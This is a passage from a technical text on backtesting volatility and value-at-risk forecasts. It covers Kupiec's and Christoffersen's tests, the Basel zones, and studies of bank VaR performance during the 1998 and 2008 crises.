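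The 20-day window, from 8 October to 4 November, already contained some large moves. The index fell 1.3 percent on 8 October (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed as oil price surges*, 2026), 1.9 percent on 14 October (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026*, 2026) and 2.6 percent on 22 October (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026). Moves around 20 October were milder (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings*, 2026). The index rose 0.8 percent on 3 November (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks trade mixed as chips rebound*, 2026). The 1,421-point loss reported in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* implies a close of about 25,736 on 4 November, up 1.4 percent on the day.

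Only some of the 20 daily closes are needed to put a ceiling on how many standard deviations the fall was. If *m* logarithmic returns add up to *R*, their squares add up to at least *R*²/*m*, a minimum they reach only when all the returns are equal. The squares of nine single-day returns from these reports add up to 17.6, in squared percentage points. The total changes over the other eleven days imply that the squares of those days' returns add up to at least 3.9. All 20 squares therefore add up to at least 21.5, so the moving standard deviation was at least √(21.5/20), or 1.04 percent. The fall was 5.7 percent as a logarithmic return, so it was at most 5.7/1.04, or 5.5, standard deviations.

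The true figure was probably lower, because prices do not move by equal amounts every day. If the other eleven days were as volatile as those nine, the standard deviation was about 1.4 percent and the fall was about four standard deviations. Under a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, a fall of at least four standard deviations happens about once in 125 years of trading, and a fall of at least 5.5 about once in 200,000 years. Under a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, such falls happen about once in 20 months and once in five years. A large fall in a fat-tailed market therefore does not prove that the volatility forecast for that day was bad.

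## Counting misses and deciding whether coverage is wrong

Even a correct forecast's realised coverage rarely equals its nominal coverage exactly, because the number of misses varies by chance from year to year. The analyst therefore has to work out how much the count can differ from its expected value before chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

### The procedure

The whole check takes five steps:

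1. Choose the length of the test and the coverage expected from each band before starting.
2. Before each trading day, record the forecast mean and standard deviation, and never revise them.
3. After the close, calculate the standardised return.
4. Record whether the result lies within one, two and three, and on which side any miss falls.
5. At the end, count the misses for each band and compare the counts with the binomial distribution.

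The binomial distribution gives the probability of *x* misses in *T* days if each day has the same probability *p* of a miss and the days are independent:

$$P(X=x)=\binom{T}{x}p^x(1-p)^{T-x}$$

The expected number of misses is *Tp*, and its standard deviation is √(*Tp*(1 − *p*)). The table applies these formulas to a 250-day trading year, assuming normal returns and a correct forecast.

| Count over 250 days | Expected | Standard deviation | Range in at least 95% of years |
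|---|---|---|---|
| Returns within 1 standard deviation | 171 | 7 | 156 to 185 |
| Returns beyond 2 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 6 to 18 |
| Returns beyond 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 to 2 |

A band of two standard deviations can therefore miss 6 times in one year and 18 times in the next without giving the analyst any reason to change the model. Its realised coverage can range from 92.8% to 97.6%.

A year with no misses beyond three standard deviations is very weak evidence that the band is right. A correct normal forecast produces such a year 51 percent of the time, and a forecast with 99.3 percent coverage, which has more than twice as many misses, still produces one 17 percent of the time. A year's count also can't show that the band is too wide, because it can't fall below zero. The probability of no misses under a correct forecast drops below 5 percent only after 1,108 trading days, almost four and a half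 years.

The analyst can replace the normal percentages with others that suit the forecast. If returns are normal but the forecast comes from a 20-day window, the noise in the estimate lowers expected coverage at two standard deviations to 94.1 percent. The expected number of misses is then 14.8 a year, so 18 misses are not unusual.

### Kupiec's test

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, turned this comparison into a standard test. It compares the probability of the observed record under two miss rates, the rate that occurred, *x*/*T*, and the intended rate, *p*:

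$$LR = 2\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-x/T}{1-p}\right)^{T-x}\left(\frac{x/T}{p}\right)^{x}\right]$$

The statistic is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. With enough data and a correct forecast, it exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so analysts usually reject a forecast when the statistic is higher than that.

Suppose a two-standard-deviation band misses 20 times in 250 days. The observed rate is 8 percent, the intended rate is 4.55 percent, and the statistic is

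$$2\left[20\ln\frac{0.08}{0.0455}+230\ln\frac{0.92}{0.9545}\right] = 2\,(11.29-8.47) = 5.6$$

The test rejects the forecast. With 18 misses, the statistic would be 3.5 and the forecast would pass. Engle counted 75 misses beyond three standard deviations in 10,667 days, which gives a statistic of 51, so chance cannot explain why there were more misses than a normal distribution predicts.

The 3.84 threshold is unreliable when the expected number of misses is small. A correct 99 percent VaR has no misses in 8.1 percent of 250-day years. Campbell points out that the formula then contains the logarithm of zero. The usual fix sets that term to zero, which gives a statistic of 5.0 and a rejection. The test also rejects when there are seven or more misses, so it rejects a correct VaR in 9.5 percent of years instead of the intended 5 percent. Calculating the binomial probabilities directly is safer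 when so few misses are expected.

### How much data the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a wrong forecast. The next table shows the power of each count over 250 days when returns are normal and the analyst rejects the forecast if the count falls outside the ranges above.

| Forecast standard deviation | Within 1 | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent too low | 37% | 43% | 25% |
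| 20 percent too low | 93% | 97% | 78% |

One year of daily returns is enough to catch most forecasts that are 20 percent too low, but an error of 10 percent usually goes unnoticed. The analyst needs about 790 days, or just over three years, to catch the smaller error nine times out of ten with the two-standard-deviation band. Fat tails take longer to detect with the three-standard-deviation band. Telling 99.3 percent coverage from 99.7 percent with the same reliability takes roughly 2,000 days, or eight years. Gelman says the check works with "lots of calibration data," which here means several years of daily returns.

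VaR tests have the same problem. Campbell cites Kupiec's finding that a year of data gives only a 65 percent chance of catching a bank that reports its 97 percent VaR as its 99 percent VaR. Two years of data raise the chance to about 90 percent. If returns are normally distributed, such a bank understates its VaR by about 20 percent, because its reported limit lies 1.88 standard deviations below the mean instead of 2.33.

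Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, ran incorrect VaR models on simulated samples of 500 days and applied several tests, including one based on the number of misses. In most cases the tests detected the wrong model less than 75 percent of the time, and often less than half the time. They were better at detecting a wrong distribution than a wrong account of how volatility changes. Passing one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model follows volatility well.

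### The Basel zones

Bank regulation is the best-known use of the count. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a test of 99 percent VaR in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank counts the days in the past 250 on which it lost more than its one-day VaR. Up to four misses put it in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (originally yellow), and ten or more in the red zone.

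The Basel Committee used three zones because any single cut-off would either reject too many correct models or accept too many bad ones. The probabilities below come from its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which assumes that days are independent.

| True coverage of the VaR | Green, 0–4 misses | Amber, 5–9 | Red, 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
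| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model leaves the green zone in about one year in nine. Over ten separate years, it has a 68 percent chance of leaving at least once. A model with 98 percent coverage misses twice as often as it should but still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone. Reaching the red zone is much stronger evidence that coverage is wrong, since a correct model almost never misses ten times in a year if the days are independent.

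Under the Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, the supervisor multiplies the capital requirement from the bank's model by a factor that rises with the number of misses: 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2.00 in the red zone. Ten misses put the bank in the red zone, which raises the requirement a third above its green-zone level. The supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model.

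The bank has to count misses in two ways and report the higher number. One count uses its actual profits and losses, which include trading during the day. The other uses the profits and losses it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions, which is a cleaner test of the forecast. Both exclude fees, because steady fee income could hide losses that the model should have predicted.

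Each trading desk also has its own test, based on a VaR that gives the latest 12 months of data equal weight. A desk must stop using its model if it has more than 12 misses at the 99 percent level or more than 30 at the 97.5 percent level in a year. These limits are loose. A desk whose 99 percent VaR covers 96 percent of outcomes would exceed the limit of 12 in only about one year in five.

One year's result also depends on that year's market conditions. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (Gordy and McNeil, 2019) describes a study of five large American banks from 2001 to 2014. The banks' VaR forecasts were too high in the calm years before and after the financial crisis, and too low at all five banks from 2007 to 2009. In a count of misses over the whole period, these opposite errors could have offset each other.

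The zones were still in the Basel standard in August 2026, but fewer banks may depend on them. The latest reforms, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, and keep VaR for the test. Banks can avoid the test by using the regulators' standardised formula instead of their own models. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which were already under the new rules, chose the formula. The European Union granted temporary relief in June 2026, but Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, found that it had done little to encourage banks there to use their own models. In November, Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, reported that risk managers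 expect further reform to bring only a small increase in the use of banks' own models.

### Telling a wrong scale from a wrong shape

Any one of the three counts can mislead an analyst who looks at it alone. Suppose 77 percent of returns fall within one forecast standard deviation, instead of the 68 percent expected for normal returns. The forecast may be 20 percent too high, so that the band reaches 1.2 true standard deviations, or the forecast may be right and the returns may follow a Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Both explanations give coverage of 77.0 percent.

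The two cases differ clearly at two standard deviations, where the forecast that is too high covers 98.4 percent of normal returns and the correct forecast covers 95.3 percent of fat-tailed returns. The table gives the expected counts over 250 days.

| Returns and forecast | Within 1 | Beyond 2 | Beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal returns, correct forecast | 171 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| Normal returns, forecast 20 percent too high | 192 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
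| Normal returns, forecast 20 percent too low | 144 | 27.4 | 4.1 |
| Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, correct forecast | 192 | 11.9 | 3.3 |

If about 192 returns fall within one standard deviation, a year of data is usually enough to choose between a high forecast and fat tails as the explanation. Attributing seven or fewer misses beyond two standard deviations to a high forecast, and eight or more to fat tails, is correct more than 90 percent of the time, whichever explanation is true.

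Three or four misses beyond three standard deviations may come from fat tails or from a forecast that is 20 percent too low. Counting the outcomes within one standard deviation shows which is the cause. Widening every band would correct a low forecast, but with fat tails it would make the narrower bands even less accurate.

Errors in scale and shape can also partly cancel. If returns follow this t-distribution and the forecast is 20 percent too low, the one-standard-deviation band covers about 68 percent of returns, which looks correct, but the two-standard-deviation band covers only about 91 percent.

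### One test for all the bands

Testing each band separately gives the analyst three chances to reject a correct forecast. A joint test avoids this by sorting returns into buckets that don't overlap and comparing the whole set of counts with the expected ones. Pearson's version, which Campbell recommends for VaR, adds up the squared differences, each divided by its expected count:

$$Q=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

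Here *O* is the observed count in a bucket, *E* is the expected count and *k* is the number of buckets. If the forecast is correct, *Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. The approximation is poor if a bucket's expected count is much below five, so with one year of data the analyst should merge everything beyond two standard deviations into one bucket. For three buckets, the 5 percent threshold is 5.99.

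The two explanations for 77 percent coverage would typically produce counts like these:

| | Within 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Beyond 2 | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected under the normal distribution | 170.7 | 68.0 | 11.4 | |
| Fat tails, correct forecast | 192 | 46 | 12 | 9.8 |
| Normal returns, forecast too high | 192 | 54 | 4 | 10.3 |

The test rejects the normal benchmark in both cases with almost the same *Q*, but the individual terms show what caused each rejection. With fat tails, 7.1 of the 9.8 comes from the shortage of returns between one and two standard deviations, and almost none from beyond two. With the high forecast, the largest term is 4.8, from the shortage of returns beyond two. An analyst who had tested only the two-standard-deviation band would have accepted the fat-tailed returns as normal.

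Campbell compared the joint test with Kupiec's on simulated years of data, using buckets divided at the 1, 5 and 10 percent VaR. When the VaR was 15 percent too low, the joint test rejected it 64 percent of the time, and Kupiec's test at the 1 percent level rejected it 44 percent of the time. When the VaR was 25 percent too low, the rates were 94 and 80 percent. The joint test is more powerful because the extra buckets contain many more returns than the extreme tail.

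The joint test improved much less on Kupiec's test when the forecast was wrong about timing. In the same simulations, volatility changed continually, but a forecast that assumed constant volatility failed the joint test only 33 percent of the time and Kupiec's 26 percent. The EWMA forecast failed each test about 5 percent of the time, no more often than a correct forecast would. Campbell attributes this to how closely EWMA approximated the true risk.

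Gordy and McNeil show that Pearson's test belongs to a larger family in which the user chooses how much weight each part of the distribution gets. They argue that this choice should depend on which errors matter to the user, not only on which test has the most power. A risk manager, for example, may have little use for a test that rejects a model because it describes ordinary gains incorrectly.

### Overlapping returns

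All of these calculations treat each day as separate evidence, which is often wrong for returns measured over several days. If an analyst calculates a ten-day return every day, each return shares nine days with the next, and a single crash can cause ten misses in a row. A year contains 250 of these returns but only 25 separate ten-day periods.

The overlap makes the number of misses much more variable without changing its expected value. If daily returns are normal and independent, a correct two-standard-deviation band for ten-day returns still misses about 11 times on average, but the standard deviation of the count rises from 3.3 to about 7. An analyst who rejects the forecast whenever the count falls outside 6 to 18 will then reject a correct forecast roughly a third of the time.

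Using only separate ten-day periods avoids the overlap but leaves 25 returns a year, with about one expected miss. The original Basel rule set capital from a ten-day VaR but tested a one-day VaR, because the Committee thought a bank's positions change too much in ten days for a ten-day comparison to mean much. Testing one-day VaR also avoids overlap.

### Trying many windows

Choosing the best of several forecasts after seeing their results also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a forecast's two-standard-deviation bands really cover only 91 percent of returns, and a forecast passes if it has 18 or fewer misses in a year. This forecast has a 19 percent chance of passing. If an analyst tries five such forecasts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 65 percent. Forecasts with different window lengths use the same returns, so their results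 are correlated and the true chance is between 19 and 65 percent.

The analyst can avoid this by choosing the window on one stretch of data and testing it once on a later stretch. If no later data exist, the analyst should at least report how many windows they tried and the coverage of each. Lunde and Hansen had to allow for the same problem when they looked for the best of 330 volatility models.

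### Testing many assets

A year of returns on 100 shares gives 25,000 results, which looks like ample data. But shares tend to fall together, so one bad day can produce dozens of misses. If the misses of any two shares have correlation *r*, then *N* shares carry only as much information about average coverage as

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. If the returns on any two shares are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, their misses beyond two standard deviations have a correlation of about 0.09. By this formula, 100 shares are worth only about ten independent ones, and adding more shares could never raise the figure much above 11. In real markets the gain may be smaller still, because volatility often rises across all shares at once.

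Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in average coverage. If a 99 percent VaR covers 98 percent of outcomes for half the assets and 100 percent for the rest, average coverage is exactly 99 percent. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) pools assets in overlapping groups and tests the group with the largest deviation. It arranges the assets in a circle and treats every run of *q* neighbours as a group. With four assets in groups of two, alternating errors of +1 and −1 percentage points cancel in every group. Adding a fifth asset prevents this, because two neighbours must then have errors of the same sign. In general, errors cannot cancel in every group if the number of assets and the group size have no common factor greater than 1.

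Chen and Zhou multiply each day's deviations by a random number and repeat this many times to find out how large a deviation chance could produce. All assets get the same number on a given day, which preserves the correlations between them. Their proof that the test works assumes that the dependence between assets fades quickly as the assets get further apart in some ordering. That is doubtful for shares, since a market crash affects nearly all of them at once, though it may be reasonable for rainfall at distant weather stations.

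## Whether the misses come in clusters

A count of misses over a year can hide the days on which a band is too narrow, as in the earlier example of normal returns with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent on half of all days and 1.5 percent on the other half. The overall variance is the average of 0.25 and 2.25, or 1.25, so the overall standard deviation is 1.12 percent. A forecaster who uses that figure every day gets this coverage:

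| Band | Calm days | Turbulent days | All days | Normal benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 97.5% | 54.4% | 75.9% | 68.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 100.0% | 86.4% | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The two-standard-deviation band reaches 2.24 percent on each side. That is 4.5 true standard deviations on a calm day but only 1.5 on a turbulent one. In a 250-day year the band misses about 17 times instead of 11, and nearly all the misses fall on turbulent days.

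An analyst who saw only the overall figures would probably blame fat tails. Coverage at one and three standard deviations is close to that of a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and the kurtosis is well above the normal value of 3:

$$\kappa = \frac{3\,E[\sigma^4]}{(E[\sigma^2])^2} = \frac{3 \times 2.5625}{1.5625} = 4.9$$

Each day's return in this example is normally distributed, so changing variance explains all the fat tails. Boucher and colleagues found that changing variance explains only part of the fat tails in real markets.

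### Coverage given what was known

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature implicitly assumed a constant variance, even where this was clearly false, and tested only average coverage. Christoffersen's stricter standard is conditional coverage. If a band should miss with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{miss on day } t \mid \text{information up to day } t-1) = p$$

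on every day. Nothing the forecaster knew in advance should help predict a miss. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, divide this into two requirements. Misses must have the right overall frequency, and they must be independent of one another. A record of misses should then look like a series of tosses of a coin that lands on "miss" with probability *p*.

The standard depends on what the forecaster could have known. Suppose a fair coin decided each morning whether the day would be calm or turbulent. Past returns would not help predict volatility, so the constant band would have the same 6.8 percent chance of a miss every day and its misses would not cluster. A slightly wider constant band would be correct.

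In real markets, calm and turbulent days come in long stretches. After a miss, the market in the example is almost certainly in a turbulent stretch, so the chance of another miss the next day is about 14 percent, compared with about 6 percent after a day without a miss. A forecaster can use this difference to improve the next day's forecast.

### Counting what follows a miss

Christoffersen's test compares these two probabilities. The analyst goes through the record and sorts each pair of consecutive days by whether each day was a miss. Suppose a two-standard-deviation band misses 12 times in 250 days, which is almost exactly the 11.4 expected, and three of the misses come directly after another miss. If neither the first nor the last day was a miss, the 249 pairs are:

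| | No miss next day | Miss next day | Miss rate next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a day without a miss | 228 | 9 | 3.8% |
| After a miss | 9 | 3 | 25.0% |
| All pairs | 237 | 12 | 4.8% |

Let $n_{01}$ be the number of times a miss followed a day without one, $n_{11}$ the number of times a miss followed a miss, and so on. The miss rates in the last column are $\pi_{01}$, $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi$. The independence statistic compares the probability of the record under two separate miss rates with its probability under a single one:

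$$LR_{ind} = 2\ln\frac{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{n_{11}}}{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\pi^{n_{01}+n_{11}}}$$

The test statistic for this table is 6.2. This exceeds the usual 5 percent threshold of 3.84, the same as in Kupiec's coverage test, so the analyst rejects independence. If twelve misses were scattered at random over the year, three or more such pairs would occur only about 1 percent of the time.

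Adding Kupiec's statistic to the independence statistic gives a joint test of conditional coverage, with a threshold of 5.99. Kupiec's statistic is 0.04 here, because the number of misses is close to the expected number, and the total of 6.2 just exceeds the threshold. This result depends on very few days, since with two adjacent pairs of misses instead of three, the independence statistic would be 2.5 and the forecast would pass.

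### Clusters that the next-day test overlooks

The test compares each day only with the day before, so it can overlook an obvious cluster. If all 12 misses fell within three months but never on consecutive days, the independence statistic would be just 1.2.

The constant band from the start of this section would usually pass too. Suppose the first half of the year is calm and the second half turbulent. A typical record has 17 misses, all in the second half. If 17 misses were scattered at random, they would all fall in the same half of the year less than once in 65,000 years. But only about two of the misses directly follow another miss, so the independence statistic is just 0.6. Adding Kupiec's statistic of 2.5 gives about 3.1, well below the threshold of 5.99.

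Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, say this weakness arises because the standard tests look for misses that depend on earlier misses. Misses can also cluster because their probability changes between calm and turbulent periods, even if one miss has no effect on the next. Ziggel and colleagues argue that tests based on consecutive days often fail to detect these changes, which risk managers most need to know about. Christoffersen's test nevertheless remained one of the most widely used in practice.

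Intraday returns add another difficulty. If only the first five minutes of each trading day are unusually volatile, misses tend to recur 78 intervals apart and rarely in neighbouring intervals. Dumitrescu and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work. An analyst can adapt the test to compare intervals one cycle apart, or run a regression that lets the probability of a miss vary with the time of day.

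### Longer gaps, past forecasts and blocks of days

Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier proposed in 2004 to test the number of days between misses. If a forecast is correct, the chance of a miss is the same however long ago the last one occurred, and the probability of a gap of *d* days is

$$P(D=d) = (1-p)^{d-1}p$$

For a two-standard-deviation band, the average gap between misses is 22 days. Without clustering, about 21 percent of gaps should last five days or less, and about 6 percent should last more than 60. Clustering produces too many gaps at both extremes. The duration test fits a Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter *b*, and checks whether *b* differs significantly from 1. The chance of a miss is constant when *b* is 1, but when *b* is below 1 it is highest just after a miss and then declines. The test also has to allow for the incomplete gaps at the start and end of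 the record, because only their minimum length is known.

Engle and Simone Manganelli took a different approach, now known as the dynamic quantile test. It checks whether anything known the day before helps predict a miss. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, use a version with yesterday's result and the latest VaR forecast:

$$\ln\frac{P(I_t=1)}{1-P(I_t=1)} = a + b_1 I_{t-1} + b_2\,VaR_t$$

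*I* is 1 on a day with a miss and 0 otherwise. For a correct forecast, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are zero and *a* gives the intended miss rate. Including the VaR matters because a slow model's misses tend to come when its forecasts are low. Yesterday's result may give little information about the state of the market, but the forecast level changes slowly and can be informative for weeks.

Dumitrescu and colleagues divide the record into blocks, count the misses in each one and compare the counts with the binomial distribution. They recommend 25-day blocks, which split the half-calm, half-turbulent year into five blocks with no misses and five with three or four. The simplest joint version of the test checks both the average count and how much the counts vary. Its statistic for this year is about 16, above the threshold of 5.99, whereas Christoffersen's joint statistic was only 3.1.

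They also tried the test on real share indices, using simple linear models that they knew to be wrong. The models forecast 250 days of the S&P 500 in the 1950s and 250 days of Japan's Nikkei around 1991. The block test found clusters of misses in both series, but Christoffersen's independence test did not.

### How often the tests catch a slow forecast

Berkowitz and colleagues compared the tests on simulated data modelled on four trading desks at a large international bank. They fitted a GARCH model to each desk's daily profits and losses, used it to simulate new records, and computed VaR by historical simulation over the past 250 days. This VaR reacts to changes in volatility about as slowly as a 250-day moving standard deviation.

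The table shows how often each test rejected the VaR over 1,000 days. Each test would reject a correct VaR 10 percent of the time, so a rate near or below 10 percent means the test cannot detect the fault.

| VaR and desk | Kupiec | Christoffersen, joint | Duration, whole days | Dynamic quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, desk 1 | 3% | 17% | 34% | 62% |
| 99%, desk 2 | 7% | 17% | 42% | 53% |
| 99%, desk 3 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 53% |
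| 99%, desk 4 | 9% | 20% | 50% | 57% |
| 95%, desk 1 | 2% | 25% | 68% | 69% |
| 95%, desk 2 | 16% | 28% | 78% | 70% |
| 95%, desk 3 | 0% | 6% | 5% | 51% |
| 95%, desk 4 | 15% | 28% | 84% | 73% |

Kupiec's test is nearly useless for detecting clusters of misses. A rolling window keeps the total number of misses close to its target, so the count is often closer to the target than it would be with a correct forecast. Christoffersen's test does a little better but still fails to detect the clusters at least 70 percent of the time. The dynamic quantile test is best for the 99 percent VaR, and the duration test sometimes beats it at 95 percent, where there are more misses.

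Desk 3 is an odd case because its volatility changed relatively little and only the dynamic quantile test rejected its VaR often. The test may have been detecting noise in the VaR as much as clusters of misses. A 99 percent VaR from 250 days depends on two or three extreme results. When these happen to be mild, the VaR stays too low for months and misses become more likely, even if volatility is constant.

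A single year is too short even for the best test. Over 250 days, the dynamic quantile test rejected the 99 percent VaR between 33 and 47 percent of the time. About 30 percent of these one-year samples had too few misses to compute the Weibull duration test. As with Kupiec's test, the usual thresholds are unreliable in small samples. Berkowitz and colleagues therefore simulate thousands of random records with the intended miss rate and check how many have a more extreme statistic than the actual record. An analyst can do the same for any of these tests.

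Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested a 250-day historical simulation and found that the block test had more power than Christoffersen's. With 1,000 days of a 95 percent VaR, 100-day blocks and a 5 percent significance level, the block test rejected the forecast in 82 percent of simulations, compared with 42 percent for Christoffersen's joint test. These rates cannot be compared with those in the table because the two studies simulated different returns and used different significance levels.

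The bank's own VaR forecasts for the four desks, from 2001 to 2004, gave a less tidy picture:

- Desk 1 had nine misses, exactly as expected, and passed every test.
- Desk 2 had five misses instead of eight, and failed only a version of the dynamic quantile test that used the VaRs of all four desks.
- Desk 3 had one miss instead of six, so its VaR was too high and clustering was not the problem.
- Desk 4 had four misses instead of six. It failed a duration test and a test of correlations over five days, but passed Christoffersen's.

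Desk 4 provides the best evidence of clustering, though its misses clustered in a way that a next-day test does not detect. Desk 2 failed only one of the eleven tests that Berkowitz and colleagues ran on it at the 10 percent level. This is weak evidence, because about one failure would be expected by chance.

### Six American banks and the crisis of 1998

The pattern was much clearer for whole banks. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) used the daily trading results and 99 percent VaR forecasts of six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000, with one bank's data starting in May 1997. The data provided the first direct evidence of how banks' own models had performed.

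The banks' forecasts were too cautious on average. They had 16 misses in 3,640 bank-days, where a correct VaR would have had about 36. At four of the banks, the average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss the bank exceeded on 1 percent of days.

Of the 16 misses, 14 came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. In those three months, the banks' losses exceeded their VaR on 3.6 percent of days, more than three times the intended rate. Over the rest of the period, losses exceeded VaR on only 2 of 3,255 days. The misses were also large. One bank's worst loss was more than 16 times the standard deviation of its daily results.

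Berkowitz and O'Brien compared these forecasts with those from a GARCH model fitted to each bank's past profits and losses. The GARCH model used no information about what the bank currently held, whereas the banks' own models covered tens of thousands of positions and several thousand market prices and rates. The VaRs below are in standard deviations of each bank's daily results.

| Bank | Misses, bank's VaR | Of these, Aug–Oct 1998 | Average VaR, bank | Misses, GARCH | Of these, Aug–Oct 1998 | Average VaR, GARCH |
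|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.87 | 6 | 5 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.74 | 6 | 3 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.41 | 13 | 7 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 5.22 | 4 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.62 | 12 | 4 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.72 | 2 | 1 | 2.40 |

GARCH missed on 1.2 percent of days, close to the target, and its average VaR was less than half the banks'. It missed more often than the banks' models, but usually by less. During the three crisis months, losses beyond the VaR totaled about 35 standard deviations for GARCH and 37 for the banks' models. Over the whole period, they totaled about 47 and 39.

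GARCH did this by reacting faster. At four of the five banks that had misses, its average VaR during the crisis was 80 to 250 percent higher than in the three months before. The banks' own VaRs changed by anywhere from a 20 percent fall to a 30 percent rise. Regulators required the banks to use at least a year of market data, which slowed their models. The banks' VaRs also left out fee income, and some banks added up the VaRs of separate portfolios as if all would suffer their worst losses together. Both practices made the VaR too high in normal times.

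The comparison slightly favors GARCH because its forecasts for the first 165 days, which for most banks included the start of the crisis, used parameters estimated from those same days. But Berkowitz and O'Brien report similar results for the later forecasts alone. GARCH's misses also clustered, with 20 of the 43 in the same three months.

Christoffersen's test rejected independence for the VaRs of only two banks, 2 and 3. All three of bank 1's misses fell in the crisis, but none directly followed another, so its independence statistic was 0.03. The dates of the misses were much more informative than the test. Berkowitz and O'Brien later added about 900 bank-days, up to late 2000, and found only two more misses.

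All of this evidence comes from one crisis, and the six banks were exposed to many of the same markets, so the fourteen misses in one quarter are far from independent.

### The same fault in 2008

The financial crisis was a second test. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, a study for the Federal Reserve, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) examined five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, when they date the start of the crisis, the four banks with long enough records had losses greater than their 99 percent VaR on between 0 and 0.4 percent of days. During the crisis, losses at all five banks exceeded VaR far too often.

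These errors largely cancelled over the two periods together. Four of the five banks had an overall miss rate not significantly different from 1 percent, so they would have passed Kupiec's test. But tests strongly rejected independence for all five, and almost every miss came during the crisis.

O'Brien and Szerszen also computed a VaR for each bank from its past results in three simpler ways: two-year historical simulation, one-year historical simulation, and a GARCH model. The table gives miss rates during the crisis. An asterisk marks clustering within the crisis that was significant under Christoffersen's test.

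| Bank | Bank's own VaR | Two-year window | One-year window | GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0%* | 3.8%* | 3.8%* | 3.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 6.8%* | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.7%* | 2.4%* | 3.1% |
| 4 | 5.1%* | 4.1%* | 4.1%* | 2.4%* |
| 5 | 2.7%* | 5.1%* | 3.9%* | 3.1% |

GARCH mostly removed the clustering, but it still missed two to three times as often as it should have. An analyst should read the two tests together. For example, the misses in Bank 2's own VaR did not cluster significantly within the crisis because the VaR was too low throughout, with a miss on one day in ten.

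The rolling windows failed because they adjusted too slowly. O'Brien and Szerszen measured how much of the variation in each series came from movements lasting less than a quarter of a year. These movements made up 80 to 98 percent of the variation in the size of the banks' daily gains and losses during the crisis. The share was 10 to 22 percent for the banks' own VaRs, 3 to 12 percent for the two-year window, and 32 to 90 percent for GARCH. The banks based their VaRs on one to five years of market data, and some updated those data only once a quarter.

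Because the GARCH forecasts reacted quickly, they often rose too far after a very large one-day loss. For most of the banks, the GARCH VaR was no better than the bank's own at predicting the size of the next day's gain or loss, even though its misses clustered less. A lack of clusters therefore does not prove that a forecast follows volatility well from day to day.

### Why a moving standard deviation leaves some clusters

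A moving standard deviation partly corrects itself after a miss, because the large return enters the window and widens the next band. Suppose a return of two forecast standard deviations replaces one of average size. With a 20-day window, the variance rises by 3/20, or 15 percent, and the band widens by 7 percent. With a 250-day window, the band widens by only 0.6 percent. A constant band does not widen, so its misses continue as long as the market stays turbulent.

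One such correction is far too small if volatility has doubled. The table shows the chance of a miss for a two-standard-deviation band in the earlier example, where the true standard deviation jumps from 1 to 2 percent. The calculation assumes normal returns and uses the average forecast on each day, leaving out noise.

| Trading days since the jump | 20-day window | EWMA, λ = 0.94 | 250-day window |
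|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 18.0% | 30.3% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 12.3% | 29.0% |
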